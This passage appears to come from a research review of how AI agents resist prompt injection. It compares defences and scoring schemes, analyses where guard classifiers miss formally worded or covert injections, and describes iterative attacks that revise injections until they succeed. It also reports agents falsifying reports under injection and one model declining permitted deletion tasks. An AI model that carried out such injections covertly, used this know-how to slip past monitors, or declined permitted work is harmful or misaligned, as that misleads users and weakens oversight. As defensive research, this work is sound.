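| Written hardening | 14.3% |
| Labels around untrusted text | 25.7% |
| Rewriting untrusted text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

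Written hardening put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only the bracketed text, and added a short reminder after everything the agent read. Because the reminder is always close to the latest text, the warning's effect may depend less on prompt length.

With hardening, Qwen3-4B obeyed only 1.4% of injections, while a warning had no measurable effect on the 1.5B model. Qwen3-4B has less than three times as many parameters, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. It is also from a newer generation, and the two studies used different warnings and tasks.

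Hardening affected usefulness differently across models. The share of user tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9 points for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the agents spent less effort on injected work. It fell by 17 points for Gemma-3-12B. A developer would have to measure the effect for each model.

The exact size of the security benefit is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues tested hardening on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the five models, so the comparison with the undefended agents isn't exact for every model. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. It missed 24 of the 60 successes that human reviewers identified in a check, although the check deliberately included many disputed cases. The averages combine all the attacks, so the remaining 14% could be spread evenly or concentrated in the most plausible injections.

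Other tests found much smaller benefits. In-prompt guardrails barely helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *LongPIBench*, whatever the length of the text. Liu and colleagues found that attacks in *AgentDojo* succeeded 28% of the time without a defence and 27% or 28% of the time with a warning, delimiters or repetition of the task.

The choice of defense mattered more on a stronger model. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) tested agents running GPT-4.1 on *AgentDojo*. Repeating the user's request cut the attack success rate from 54.5% to 29.9%, while adding delimiters cut it only to 51.5%.

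### How a guard model decides

Many guard models are small classifiers that score text between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5, the guard flags the text and the surrounding program can block it. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Most of these classifiers can read only a short passage at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared 14 of them. Ten had a limit of 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, and none could read more than 2,048 tokens at once. The study set them up according to the suppliers' documentation, and only four split longer text into pieces. The others ignored everything past their limit, so they would miss an injection 2,000 words into a report, however it was worded.

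Splitting the text solves that problem, but each piece adds a chance of a false alarm, as with the segments in *LongPIBench*. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven guard models this way on legal contracts. The median contract had 13 pieces of about 512 tokens. If errors are independent, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces rejects about 12% of harmless 13-piece contracts (1 − 0.99¹³).

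To bring this down to 5%, the developer would need a stricter threshold at which the guard wrongly flags only about 0.4% of pieces:

1 − 0.95^(1/13) ≈ 0.4%

Even then, an agent that reads 20 such contracts in one session has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The stricter threshold also lets more injections through.

In practice, errors aren't independent. For some guards, the contract a text came from explained up to 97% of the variation in scores. When errors cluster like this, the guard rejects fewer contracts than the formula predicts but tends to reject the same ones every time. It could block nearly all the documents of a company whose standard contract happens to resemble an attack.

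### Errors on long documents

Heimann and colleagues used 683 commercial contracts and 510 from a public collection. The false-alarm rates per contract, at each guard's default threshold, covered almost the full range. These are six of the eleven:

| Guard model | Commercial contracts | Public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% |
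| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% |

The smaller Prompt Guard 2, which had no false alarms, was no better than chance at telling contracts with injections from the originals. The researchers added injections to 60 contracts from each collection and compared each guard's score for a contract with and without the injection. Random scoring would give the altered version the higher score about half the time, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 did so 49% of the time on one collection and 51% on the other. Horizon Labs' guard, which its developer trained on injections in documents, did so about 89% of the time. But it also tended to give higher scores to contracts with a harmless insertion, so part of that result was a response to any added text.

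The best guard caught 38% of the injections in commercial contracts and about 32% in public ones when thresholds were set to allow false alarms on 1% of contracts. Five simple text-search patterns caught 22% in each collection, with false alarms on at most 0.3% of contracts.

A guard's error rate on one kind of document may not apply to another. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of harmless long documents, depending on the task. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 in the contract study flagged 1% or fewer. Another detector, PIShield, raised no false alarms in *LongPIBench* but missed 13% to 85% of the injections, which claimed authority.

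Surrounding text can also hide an injection that a guard would otherwise catch. Heimann and colleagues took blunt injections that each guard flagged on their own and inserted them into contract excerpts. Horizon Labs' guard still flagged 99% of the resulting texts and PIGuard 54%, but ProtectAI v1 flagged only 2%.

The content of the surrounding text may matter more than its length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2's score for an injection fell toward zero inside a coherent document but rose inside meaningless padding of the same length. A test that uses only such padding could therefore overestimate how well this guard works on real emails.

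Cutting text into smaller pieces doesn't reliably help, because the best size depends on the guard. When Heimann and colleagues gave the guards harmless contract excerpts of different lengths, DistilBERT flagged nearly everything longer than about 24 tokens, which is shorter than many single sentences. The first version of Prompt Guard instead made many more errors on short excerpts than on long ones, and its false-alarm rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens.

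### Guard models and plausible wording

The contract study also tested wording directly, using 504 sentences written to vary in what they asked for, whom they addressed and how they began. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave plain instructions an average score of 0.04. Adding a stock order to ignore earlier instructions raised this to about 0.94, while adding a formal contract opening lowered it slightly. The guard reacted much more to a familiar attack phrase than to the instruction itself.

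Most of the other guards had similar problems. Seven of the eleven gave an instruction a lower score when it explicitly addressed an AI system, even though such wording is usually a warning sign in a contract. The best guard flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones in the same style. For every other guard, the gap was at most 14 points.

These guards therefore work best on blunt override commands, which newer models already tend to resist, and worst on formal, plausible wording. Adding one to an agent could easily lower the average attack success rate without blocking the most effective injections.

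Llama Guard and Qwen Guard have a different limitation. Their developers built them to detect unsafe content in conversations, such as advice on making weapons. An injected request to change a file's permissions contains no such content. In *INFUSE*, both were given a prompt specifically about attempts to override instructions, yet they lowered the ASR only from 58% to about 44%. Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to the set-up they tested.

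### Language models as filters

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with better results. In *PromptArmor*, the model checks each tool result for an injection and copies out any injected text it finds. A program then deletes the matching words before the agent reads the rest. The agent can continue with the user's task, whereas a filter that rejects the whole tool result might leave it without information it needs.

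Shi and colleagues tested this on *AgentDojo*, with GPT-4.1 running the agents:

| Filter | False alarms | Misses | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

An attack counted as successful if any of four wordings worked, so the 0% with the GPT-4.1 filter means that the agent rejected all four wordings of every attack. Under attack, agents also completed more of their tasks with the GPT-4.1 filter (72%) than without a filter (64%) or with the DeBERTa classifier (30%).

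The filter needs a capable model. The smallest version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of harmless text. With its reasoning mode on, it missed 76% of injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors in either mode.

The filter's instructions also mattered, at least for an older model. Adding a definition of prompt injection to GPT-3.5's prompt reduced the share of injections it missed from 60% to 16%, but raised its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 11%.

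This test used four familiar wordings, such as fake system messages and orders to ignore earlier instructions, and none had a long cover story. *AgentDojo* also uses fairly short tool results, so the error rates may not apply to long documents.

The contract study provides some evidence on both points, because its injections included formal clauses that read like ordinary legal text. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the contract with the injection the higher score in every pair and flagged none of the clean contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, ranked about 97% of the pairs correctly and wrongly flagged 2% of commercial contracts and 5% of public ones.

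Haiku often mistook harmless instructions to AI systems for injections. It flagged at least 80% of the contracts in which a clause only asked AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date in their summaries. Having Opus recheck everything Haiku flagged removed these false alarms. Together, the two models still caught 90% of the injections in commercial contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

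### Is a good injection as hard to spot as a lie?

OpenAI argues that filtering out a fully developed attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It gives no detection rates to support this, but the small classifiers do fail in the way it predicts. In *Confidently Wrong*, three of them gave harmlessly worded injections inside documents average scores of 0.07, 0.005 and 0.003, far below the usual threshold.

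But larger models caught similar injections, so the classifiers' failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. A plausible injection usually combines a command with a story that justifies it. A filter can detect that a contract clause tells an AI reviewer what to conclude, even if it can't check whether the parties agreed to that clause. OpenAI's comparison with detecting lies is therefore too pessimistic for commands like this.

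The comparison works better for injections that make a claim without giving a command. One kind in the contract study stated that lawyers for both sides had already reviewed the relevant terms and found no service commitments. None of the eleven guard models could reliably tell contracts with such claims from ordinary ones. The Claude models caught some of these claims, and Haiku caught more than Opus. A filter would need to check the claim against the rest of the contract or the lawyers' records to judge it properly.

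Email probably falls between these cases. The HR email in the attack on Deep Research contained a command to send personal data to a web address, which a capable filter might detect. But genuine office emails also ask people to submit data to websites, so the filter would need information about which websites the company uses. Neither *PromptArmor* nor the contract study tested a cover story like this.

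### Limits that ignore the wording

OpenAI assumes that some attacks will fool the agent and tries to limit the damage. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie convincingly, so the company's software caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested several limits of this kind. In the strictest, a program outside the model checks every proposed action and blocks any that the user's request doesn't authorise, however persuasive the injection was.

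| Limit | Attacker's goal achieved (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Detailed checks on each action | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |

Under the strictest limit, the models still tried to carry out the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases. The limit blocked nearly all of these attempts and did not measurably reduce the models' usefulness. The smaller model even completed more tasks, because the limit also blocked the model's own unauthorised mistakes.

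All 14 successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user wanted a status report and the injection made the agent falsify it. The agent was authorised to write the report, so there was no forbidden action to block. The attack succeeded twice against the smaller model and 12 times against the larger one. For permitted actions like this, security still depends on the model's resistance, and persuasive wording could matter as much as before.

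These results are close to a best case, because the permissions were based on the same definition of an authorised action that was used to score the attacks. In practice, a developer would have to set permissions for tasks that nobody has listed in advance, and would block some legitimate actions by mistake. CaMeL, an earlier system that derives its limits from the user's request, completed 77% of *AgentDojo* tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

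Defenses can reduce task completion far more in agents with broad powers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL and another system, Progent, to their command-line agents. A single command line can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that separates safe commands from dangerous ones. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini's task completion fell from 54% to 17% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 72% to 26%. The CaMeL-style version reduced completion less, though GPT-4o-mini's still fell to 32%.

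Neither adaptation produced a measurable fall in ASR, but the scoring may have hidden some of the benefit. The judge counted an attack as successful if it influenced the agent's actions or decisions, so an attempt that the limit blocked could still count. The strictest limit in the other study would have looked nearly useless by that standard, because the models kept trying to follow the injected instructions. A fair test of a limit on actions has to record what the agent attempted separately from what it carried out.

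## What counts as partial resistance?

Partial resistance can mean that an agent obeys only some injections, such as three out of ten (an attack success rate, or ASR, of 30%), or that it starts to obey an injection and then stops. ASR doesn't measure the second kind, because it scores each trial as either 0 or 1.

A score of 0 is just as coarse, because it covers both an agent that refused the injected instruction and one that misclicked or never opened the email. Only the refusal suggests that the agent would resist a similar attack in the future.

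### Seven outcomes of one trial

The possible outcomes form a ladder, from no contact with the injection to everything the attacker wanted:

| Outcome | Evidence in the log | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Never read | The injection doesn't appear in any prompt | 0 |
| Read and ignored | The agent neither mentions it nor acts on it | 0 |
| Recognised and refused | The agent's reasoning rejects it | 0 |
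| Refused and reported | The final answer also warns the user | 0 |
| Begun but not finished | The agent takes a step toward the attacker's goal, without harm | 0, sometimes 1 |
| Partial harm | Some of the intended damage occurs | Depends on the check |
| Full harm | All of the intended damage occurs | 1 |

A yes-or-no ASR usually treats all outcomes better than partial harm the same, so an agent that warns the user scores no higher than one that leaves the email unopened. Benchmarks differ in how they score partial harm. The benchmark by Gong and colleagues counts an attack as successful once the specified error or harm appears, even if the rest of the answer is right. An injection that makes an agent announce a workshop for 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. therefore counts as a full success. A check that counts only the attacker's complete goal would score many partial harms as 0.

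The ladder leaves out whether the agent recognised an injection before obeying it, and whether it told the user what it had done. Both can vary at any level of harm, so a tester has to record them separately.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) applied a similar scheme to agents' logs. Their injections corrupt a decision that the user's task already requires. In one case, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the buyer's evidence includes a claim for a $1,074.99 refund when the order record allows only $899.99. Some injections are commands, and others are false claims about the rules or the facts.

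Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 442 attacked runs for each of two models. It checked whether the run was complete, whether the injection appeared in it, and whether the agent took the action the attack targeted. It looked for signs of resistance in the agent's reasoning only if the agent hadn't taken that action, so an agent that called the buyer's evidence suspicious but paid the inflated refund would count as having followed the injection.

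| Without a guardrail | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 12.9% | 12.0% |
| Considered and rejected | 25.1% | 44.3% |
| No visible reaction | 61.5% | 43.4% |
| Never appeared | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Incomplete run | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two models followed nearly the same share of injections, but Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected many more. Sonnet called the text manipulative in 43% of its rejections, compared with 18% for GLM-5. In the other rejections, the models mostly just followed the source that the user had named as authoritative, such as the order record. Both models flagged manipulation most often when the injection stated a new goal and least often when it made false factual claims.

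A guardrail can change this mix as well as the ASR. When the researchers repeated the user's request after every tool result, the share of injections that Sonnet followed fell from 12.0% to 5.4%. Open rejections also fell, from 44.3% to 23.3%, while runs with no visible reaction rose from 43.4% to 71.0%. Anyone checking the agent's reasoning for signs of an attack would therefore have found fewer, even though the agent was safer.

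### Injections the agent never read

The ASR is the product of two rates:

ASR = P(encounter) × P(follow | encounter)

P(encounter) is the share of trials in which the agent reads the injection, and P(follow | encounter) is the share of those trials in which it follows the injected instructions. A decrease in either can lower the attack success rate (ASR).

In May 2026, Rashidi measured both while moving an injection from the first tool result to the second and third. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each of its 20 tasks had a planned sequence of three tools.

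| Position of the injection | Encounters | Attacks that succeeded | ASR | Success given encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second tool result | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third tool result | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 29% |

The agent often finished its task before it reached the later injections, so their much lower ASR overstates how well it resisted them. When the user asked about the week's meetings, for example, the agent found the answer in the calendar and stopped. It never called the contacts tool, which contained the injection.

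If the agent had continued to obey 67% of the injections it read, the drop in encounters from 90% to 35% would still have lowered the ASR to about 23%. The drop in encounters therefore explains roughly 37 of the 50 percentage points by which the ASR fell between the first position and the third.

The other 13 points come from the lower success rate among encounters. This is weak evidence of greater resistance, because the difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 by Fisher's exact test). The number of encounters didn't change between the second and third positions, and the entire drop in ASR between them comes from two trials.

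Rashidi suggests that an agent becomes harder to divert after reading several ordinary tool results because it has more context about its real task. This is plausible, but tasks that reach a third tool also differ from those that end after one, and that difference could explain the resistance. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting neutral tool results before the injection and keeping the task the same.

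The attack success rate was 0% when Rashidi placed the injection in the fourth or fifth tool result. But no task needed more than three tools, so the agent reached the fourth result in only four trials and the fifth in one. The result of 0 out of 20 for the fifth position therefore depends on a single encounter with the injection.

Even these encounter counts are approximate. Rashidi assumed that the agent had read the injection if it called at least as many tools as the injection's position in the sequence. This assumption can be wrong if the agent calls tools in a different order, as it did at least once. A software bug also kept the injection out of the tool's output for five combinations of task and position, and counting tool calls can't detect this. Searching the agent's prompts for the injected text, as Zhang and colleagues' judge did, is more reliable.

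### Why Claude Haiku scored 0%

In Rashidi's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% at every injection position, but it used a tool in only 11 of the 20 trials where the injection was in the first tool result.

The missing tool calls probably weren't a response to the attack, because Haiku also used no tools in 9 of 20 trials without an injection. In all four attacked tasks that involved deleting data, it called no tool and instead declined, said it lacked permission, or recommended steps for the user to take. These trials show that Haiku was cautious about deleting data, but they don't measure how it treats injections in tool results. On the four tasks involving access permissions, it used a tool every time and never carried out the injected action.

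Counting only the encounters makes the result less certain. The upper end of the 95% interval is 16% for 0 successes in 20 trials, but 26% for 0 in 11.

Haiku seems to have had real resistance to the attacks. In trials where the models used tools, attacks succeeded in 0 of 11 on Haiku and 12 of 18 on GPT-4o-mini, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). This is evidence against Rashidi's warning that Haiku's ASR would move toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the tasks forced it to use tools. But because Haiku was reluctant to use tools, the sample is too small to measure how strong its resistance was.

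The same calculation helps explain how a filter works. Zhang and colleagues tested one that uses a language model to remove suspected injections from tool results. With the filter, GLM-5 followed 4.1% of all injections instead of 12.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 5.4% instead of 12.0%. The filter completely removed 58% of the injections for GLM-5 and 53% for Sonnet. Of those that at least partly got through, GLM-5 followed about 10% and Sonnet about 11%. The filter therefore protected the agents mainly by removing injections before the agents saw them. The figures before and after filtering aren't perfectly comparable, because false claims about facts got through more often than commands.

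### Ignoring an injection and refusing it

Rashidi distinguishes two reasons why an agent might read an injection without obeying it. In principled rejection, the agent recognises that the instruction is illegitimate and declines to follow it. In incidental bypass, the agent doesn't follow the instruction because it is unrelated to the agent's task. For example, an agent listing today's meetings may not connect an instruction to forward files with its task.

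Principled rejection should hold even when the attacker finds a better cover story, whereas incidental bypass depends on a poor match between the demand and the task, which the attacker can fix by tailoring the injection. Rashidi's results fit this. The agent never obeyed an injection to send a hidden copy of a thank-you email to an outsider, but it did forward a financial report that the user had asked it to find and summarise. However, the demands that always failed were also often more destructive or involved higher privileges, so the poor match may not be the only reason they failed.

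Silent refusal and bypass are hard to tell apart in practice. In one of Rashidi's examples of principled rejection, Haiku ran a permissions audit and read an instruction to change someone's access. It then reported that the audit was complete and that no immediate action was needed, without mentioning the instruction. Haiku may have silently refused, but a bypass would look the same.

Models very often don't mention injections. In the grading experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, the frontier models mentioned one in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in just 0.1% of trials, though its scores hardly changed under any injection. Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores changed the most among the frontier models, mentioned injections in more than 2.5%. GPT-4o mini was by far the easiest to influence and never mentioned them. How often a model mentions injections is therefore a poor guide to how well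 it resists them.

The frontier models reported the injection far more often when it was in the middle of the paper (4.1%) than when it was at the beginning or end (0.1%). These figures measure only how often the models mentioned the injected text, and they may have noticed it at other times without saying so.

A tester could learn more about why an agent resisted by keeping the injection's wording and changing the user's task so that the demand fits the task better. If the agent rejects injected instructions regardless of fit, it should still resist. If it had only failed to connect the demand with its task, the attack success rate (ASR) should rise.

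The same problem arises when researchers evaluate a guardrail. *Prismata* (2026), which tests a defence for web agents, points out that an attack can fail even when the defence does nothing, because the agent sometimes ignores the injection on its own. Crediting the guardrail with every failed attack would exaggerate its effect. Running the same attacks without the guardrail shows how many would have failed anyway.

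### Recognising an attack and obeying it

Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse it. Fisher read the reasoning of several models in the code-word test:

| | Qwen 3.5 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 86 | 87 |
| Recognised the injection | 62 | 81 |
| Told the user | 0 | 32 |
| Obeyed | 39 (of the 62 it recognised) | 5 |

Qwen 3.5 followed 63% of the injections it had identified as attacks, so a guardrail that only improved its detection might not have helped much. MiniMax M3 detected nearly every injection and rarely followed one, but it warned the user about fewer than half of those it detected.

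Qwen seems to have been guessing which response the test was meant to elicit. When Fisher pasted the same text into a terminal by hand, the model concluded that it was expected to refuse, and did. Even so, the traces show that a model's correct description of an attack isn't enough to count the trial as resistance, and that the tester also has to check what the model did next.

### Attacks that start but don't finish

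An agent that starts following injected instructions may stop because it realises something is wrong, or because it can't work out how to continue. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) distinguished between starting an attack and completing it. They gave web agents simple tasks on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, such as commenting on a post. The attacker could write posts, issues and comments but couldn't alter the rest of the site. The 21 attacker goals included deleting a project and changing the email address on the user's account.

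A language model judged whether the injection had diverted the agent from the user's task, and fixed rules checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Each set-up had 84 cases. These are the results for four of them, without any added warning:

| Model | Diverted | Attack completed | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% | 7% |
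| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-4o-mini looks perfectly secure if we count only completed attacks, even though the injection diverted it in more than half the cases. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of 21 attacks. In nearly half of those attacks, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It occasionally returned to the user's task, which is real partial resistance, but it also often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page while its reasoning showed it was still trying to carry out the attack.

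This kind of protection disappears as agents become more capable. OpenAI o1, which was better at navigating pages, completed the most attacks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models used different software to view and operate the websites. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current agents.

Counting only completed attacks can also hide the benefit of a guardrail. GPT-4o was diverted in 32% of cases without a written warning and 17% with one. Completed attacks fell from one to none, a change too small to show whether the warning had any effect.

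Some researchers therefore count every diversion as a success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this for its tests on WASP, to be cautious. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports an attempt rate alongside the ASR. On WASP, o1's ASR would be 86% if every diversion counted as a success and 17% if only completed attacks did.

In some of WASP's failed attacks, the agent may never have read the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that in one of the standard tasks, an agent can post the requested comment without reading the issue description that contains the injection. The paper's stricter version of the task makes the correct comment depend on the description's contents.

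An attack can also stop because a guardrail blocks it. Zhang and colleagues recorded blocked actions separately from the agent's own failed attempts. In the runs they labelled, GLM-5 issued 64 tool calls containing the attacker's changes while Progent was limiting its actions. Progent blocked 5 of them, and 52 of the attacks succeeded. The low block rate makes sense because the attacks used tools that the task required and usually changed only a value, such as the refund amount.

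### Attacks the user can't see

Two attacks with identical effects can differ in whether the user can discover them. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divide successful attacks into overt ones, which the agent's final answer reveals, and covert ones, which it does not. Suppose a user asks how much they spent in March, and an injection in a transaction record makes the agent change their password as well. The attack is overt if the answer mentions the new password and covert if it gives only the March total.

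The Covert Success Rate (CSR) and Overt Success Rate (OSR) use all trials as their denominator, so they add up to the ordinary rate:

ASR = CSR + OSR

The researchers tested several attacks on the 949 cases in *AgentDojo*. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that imitated the model's chat format had an ASR of 32.1% and a CSR of 2.6%. Their own attack, designed to stay hidden, had an ASR of 32.5% and a CSR of 23.8%. An ordinary benchmark would rate the two attacks as almost equally dangerous, although the hidden one deceived the user about nine times as often.

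The difference between covert and overt successes seems to depend on what the agent does last. In 68% of covert successes with existing attacks, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the injected action. In 71% of overt successes, it went straight from the injected action to its final answer. Agents tend to summarise their latest work, so an agent that finishes the user's task after the injected action can leave the attack out of its summary.

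This can produce surprising results for in-prompt guardrails. These figures are for the attack designed to stay hidden:

| Model | Guardrail | ASR | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 38.5% | 17.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Repeat the user's request | 18.2% | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 55.4% | 36.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Warning to ignore instructions in tool results | 56.9% | 21.0% | 35.9% |

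Repeating the user's request halved GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate (ASR), but nearly all the attacks it prevented were ones the user could have noticed, so the rate of successful covert attacks barely changed. This may be because the reminder sends the agent back to the user's task before it writes its answer. The warning didn't lower Qwen's ASR, but it made many more of the successful attacks visible to the user. Someone who looked only at the ASR would conclude that the reminder worked well and the warning was useless.

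GPT-4o labeled attacks as covert or overt based on the user's task, the attacker's goal and the final answer. The researchers checked its labels against those of another model and of people, but people did not check every combination of attack and guardrail. The user might discover a covert attack later, for example when they can't log in with their old password. An overt attack may do just as much damage as a covert one if the user doesn't read the answer carefully.

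### Three ways to score the same trials

A yes-or-no rule, a set of ordered categories and a harm-weighted score can give different answers about which agent is safer. Suppose an injection tells an agent to email a list of 100 customer records to an outsider. Two invented agents each read it in 20 trials:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Records leaked in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored or refused | 8 | 16 | 0 |
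| Started but leaked nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked part of the list | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Leaked the whole list | 1 | 4 | 100 |

With only 20 real trials, one full leak against four could easily be chance. For this example, treat the proportions as exact.

With yes-or-no scoring, the definition of a successful attack can change which agent looks safer. If the whole list must leak, the attack success rate (ASR) is 5% for agent A and 20% for agent B, so A looks safer. If leaking any record counts, the rates are 30% and 20%, so B looks safer. If starting the attack counts, they are 60% and 20%.

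**Ordered categories.** This rule uses the order of the outcomes without deciding how much worse each one is. Pick one trial at random from each agent and compare them. Agent A's outcome is worse when A does anything beyond ignoring or refusing the injection and B doesn't:

12/20 × 16/20 = 48%

Agent B's outcome is worse when B leaks the whole list and A doesn't:

4/20 × 19/20 = 19%

The outcomes are the same in the remaining 33% of comparisons. By this rule, B is safer.

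If the categories are averaged, which agent looks safer depends on the score given to each category. Scoring them from 0 to 3 gives an average of 0.95 for agent A and 0.60 for agent B, so B again looks safer. On this scale, going from a refusal to a harmless start counts as just as bad as going from a partial leak to a full one. If a full leak scores 10 instead of 3, the averages become 1.3 and 2.0, and A looks safer.

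**Harm-weighted score.** Here the tester assigns an amount of harm h to each trial and takes the average:

average harm = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

If we measure harm by the number of leaked records, agent A's average is (5 × 40 + 1 × 100) / 20 = 15 and agent B's is (4 × 100) / 20 = 20, so A is safer.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list leaked | 5% | 20% | A |
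| Worse outcome in a random pair | 48% | 19% | B |
| Average records leaked | 15 | 20 | A |

The harm-weighted score estimates how much damage to expect, which is what matters most in practice, but it depends on numbers that people may dispute. If A's partial leaks averaged more than 60 records instead of 40, B would be safer. The score also counts every leaked record as equally harmful.

The score also leaves out the six attacks that agent A began to carry out without leaking anything. Leaving them out may be reasonable if A stopped because it recognised the attack. But if A stopped because it couldn't attach a file, a more capable version might finish all six, and A's average leak would then triple to 45 records, more than twice B's. Ordered categories count these attempts, though they don't separate a leak of 40 records from one of 99.

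Cutoffs cause similar problems in published benchmarks. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tests agents that analyse databases, and one of its attacks tries to waste computing resources. This attack succeeds if a run uses more than five times as many tokens or as much time as a harmless run on the same database, so an attack that multiplied both by 4.9 would score 0. For attacks that make the agent take unauthorised actions, any unauthorised effect counts as a success, but the study also reports the full distribution of effects so that readers can apply a stricter cutoff. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, also reports the distribution for each condition alongside the binary rate.

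*MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on medical models, measures both the rate of moderate or worse outcomes and the rate of severe ones. The two rates were close when the attacker addressed the model directly. When the attack arrived indirectly, the gap was much larger for many models, because more of the failures involved framing, citations or formatting than dangerous medical advice. For those models, an attack success rate that counted moderate outcomes would overstate how often an injection could seriously harm a patient.

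## How much resistance remains when the attacker adapts and tries again?

However a tester scores the trials, the result applies only to the injections tested. If an agent refuses five short injections and five long ones in every run, it resists those ten. More runs would narrow the margin of error for those ten but wouldn't show how the agent handles an eleventh. An attacker whose first injection fails can write more, and only one has to work.

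An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence or to earlier failures. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the guardrail works and designs injections to get past it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an injection on the agent, watches what happens and changes the text.

Damianakis and Psounis explain with a simple inequality why a fixed set tends to flatter an agent. For each technique, take the share of scenarios in which the agent holds out against an attacker who uses only that technique. Then:

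lowest share among the tested techniques ≥ lowest share among all techniques

A test shows an agent's lowest resistance only if it includes the agent's weakest point, which even an adaptive search can miss. In Google tests that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, faking the boundary between conversation turns.

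### Revising failed injections

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much feedback helps an attacker. The attack program plants an injection, runs the agent and labels the result as a success, a partial success, a detection or no reaction. A language model then reads the label, a short description of what happened and the earlier attempts, and writes a new version. The program starts from a set of ready-made disguises and allows up to ten rounds for each.

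They ran it on 248 cases from *INJECAGENT* with each of four models, or 992 cases in total. The starting injections succeeded in 19 cases (1.9%). After revision, 635 (64%) succeeded. The larger total seems to include data thefts in which the agent collected the data but never sent it. If only completed thefts count, the rise is from 22 cases (2%) to 577 (58%). By that stricter count, the models compare as follows:

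| Model | Original injections | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3% | 90% |

When the attacker adapts and tries again, the weakest of the four models fails nearly three times as often as the strongest, although all four look almost equally safe on the fixed test.

Both the disguises and the feedback contributed to the increase. In the 120 Qwen cases that called for a directly harmful action, the bare demand never succeeded. One try with a disguise succeeded in 24% of cases, feedback without the disguises in 18%, and the two together in 67%. A fixed set of better-written injections would therefore have exposed part of the weakness, but much less than the full search did.

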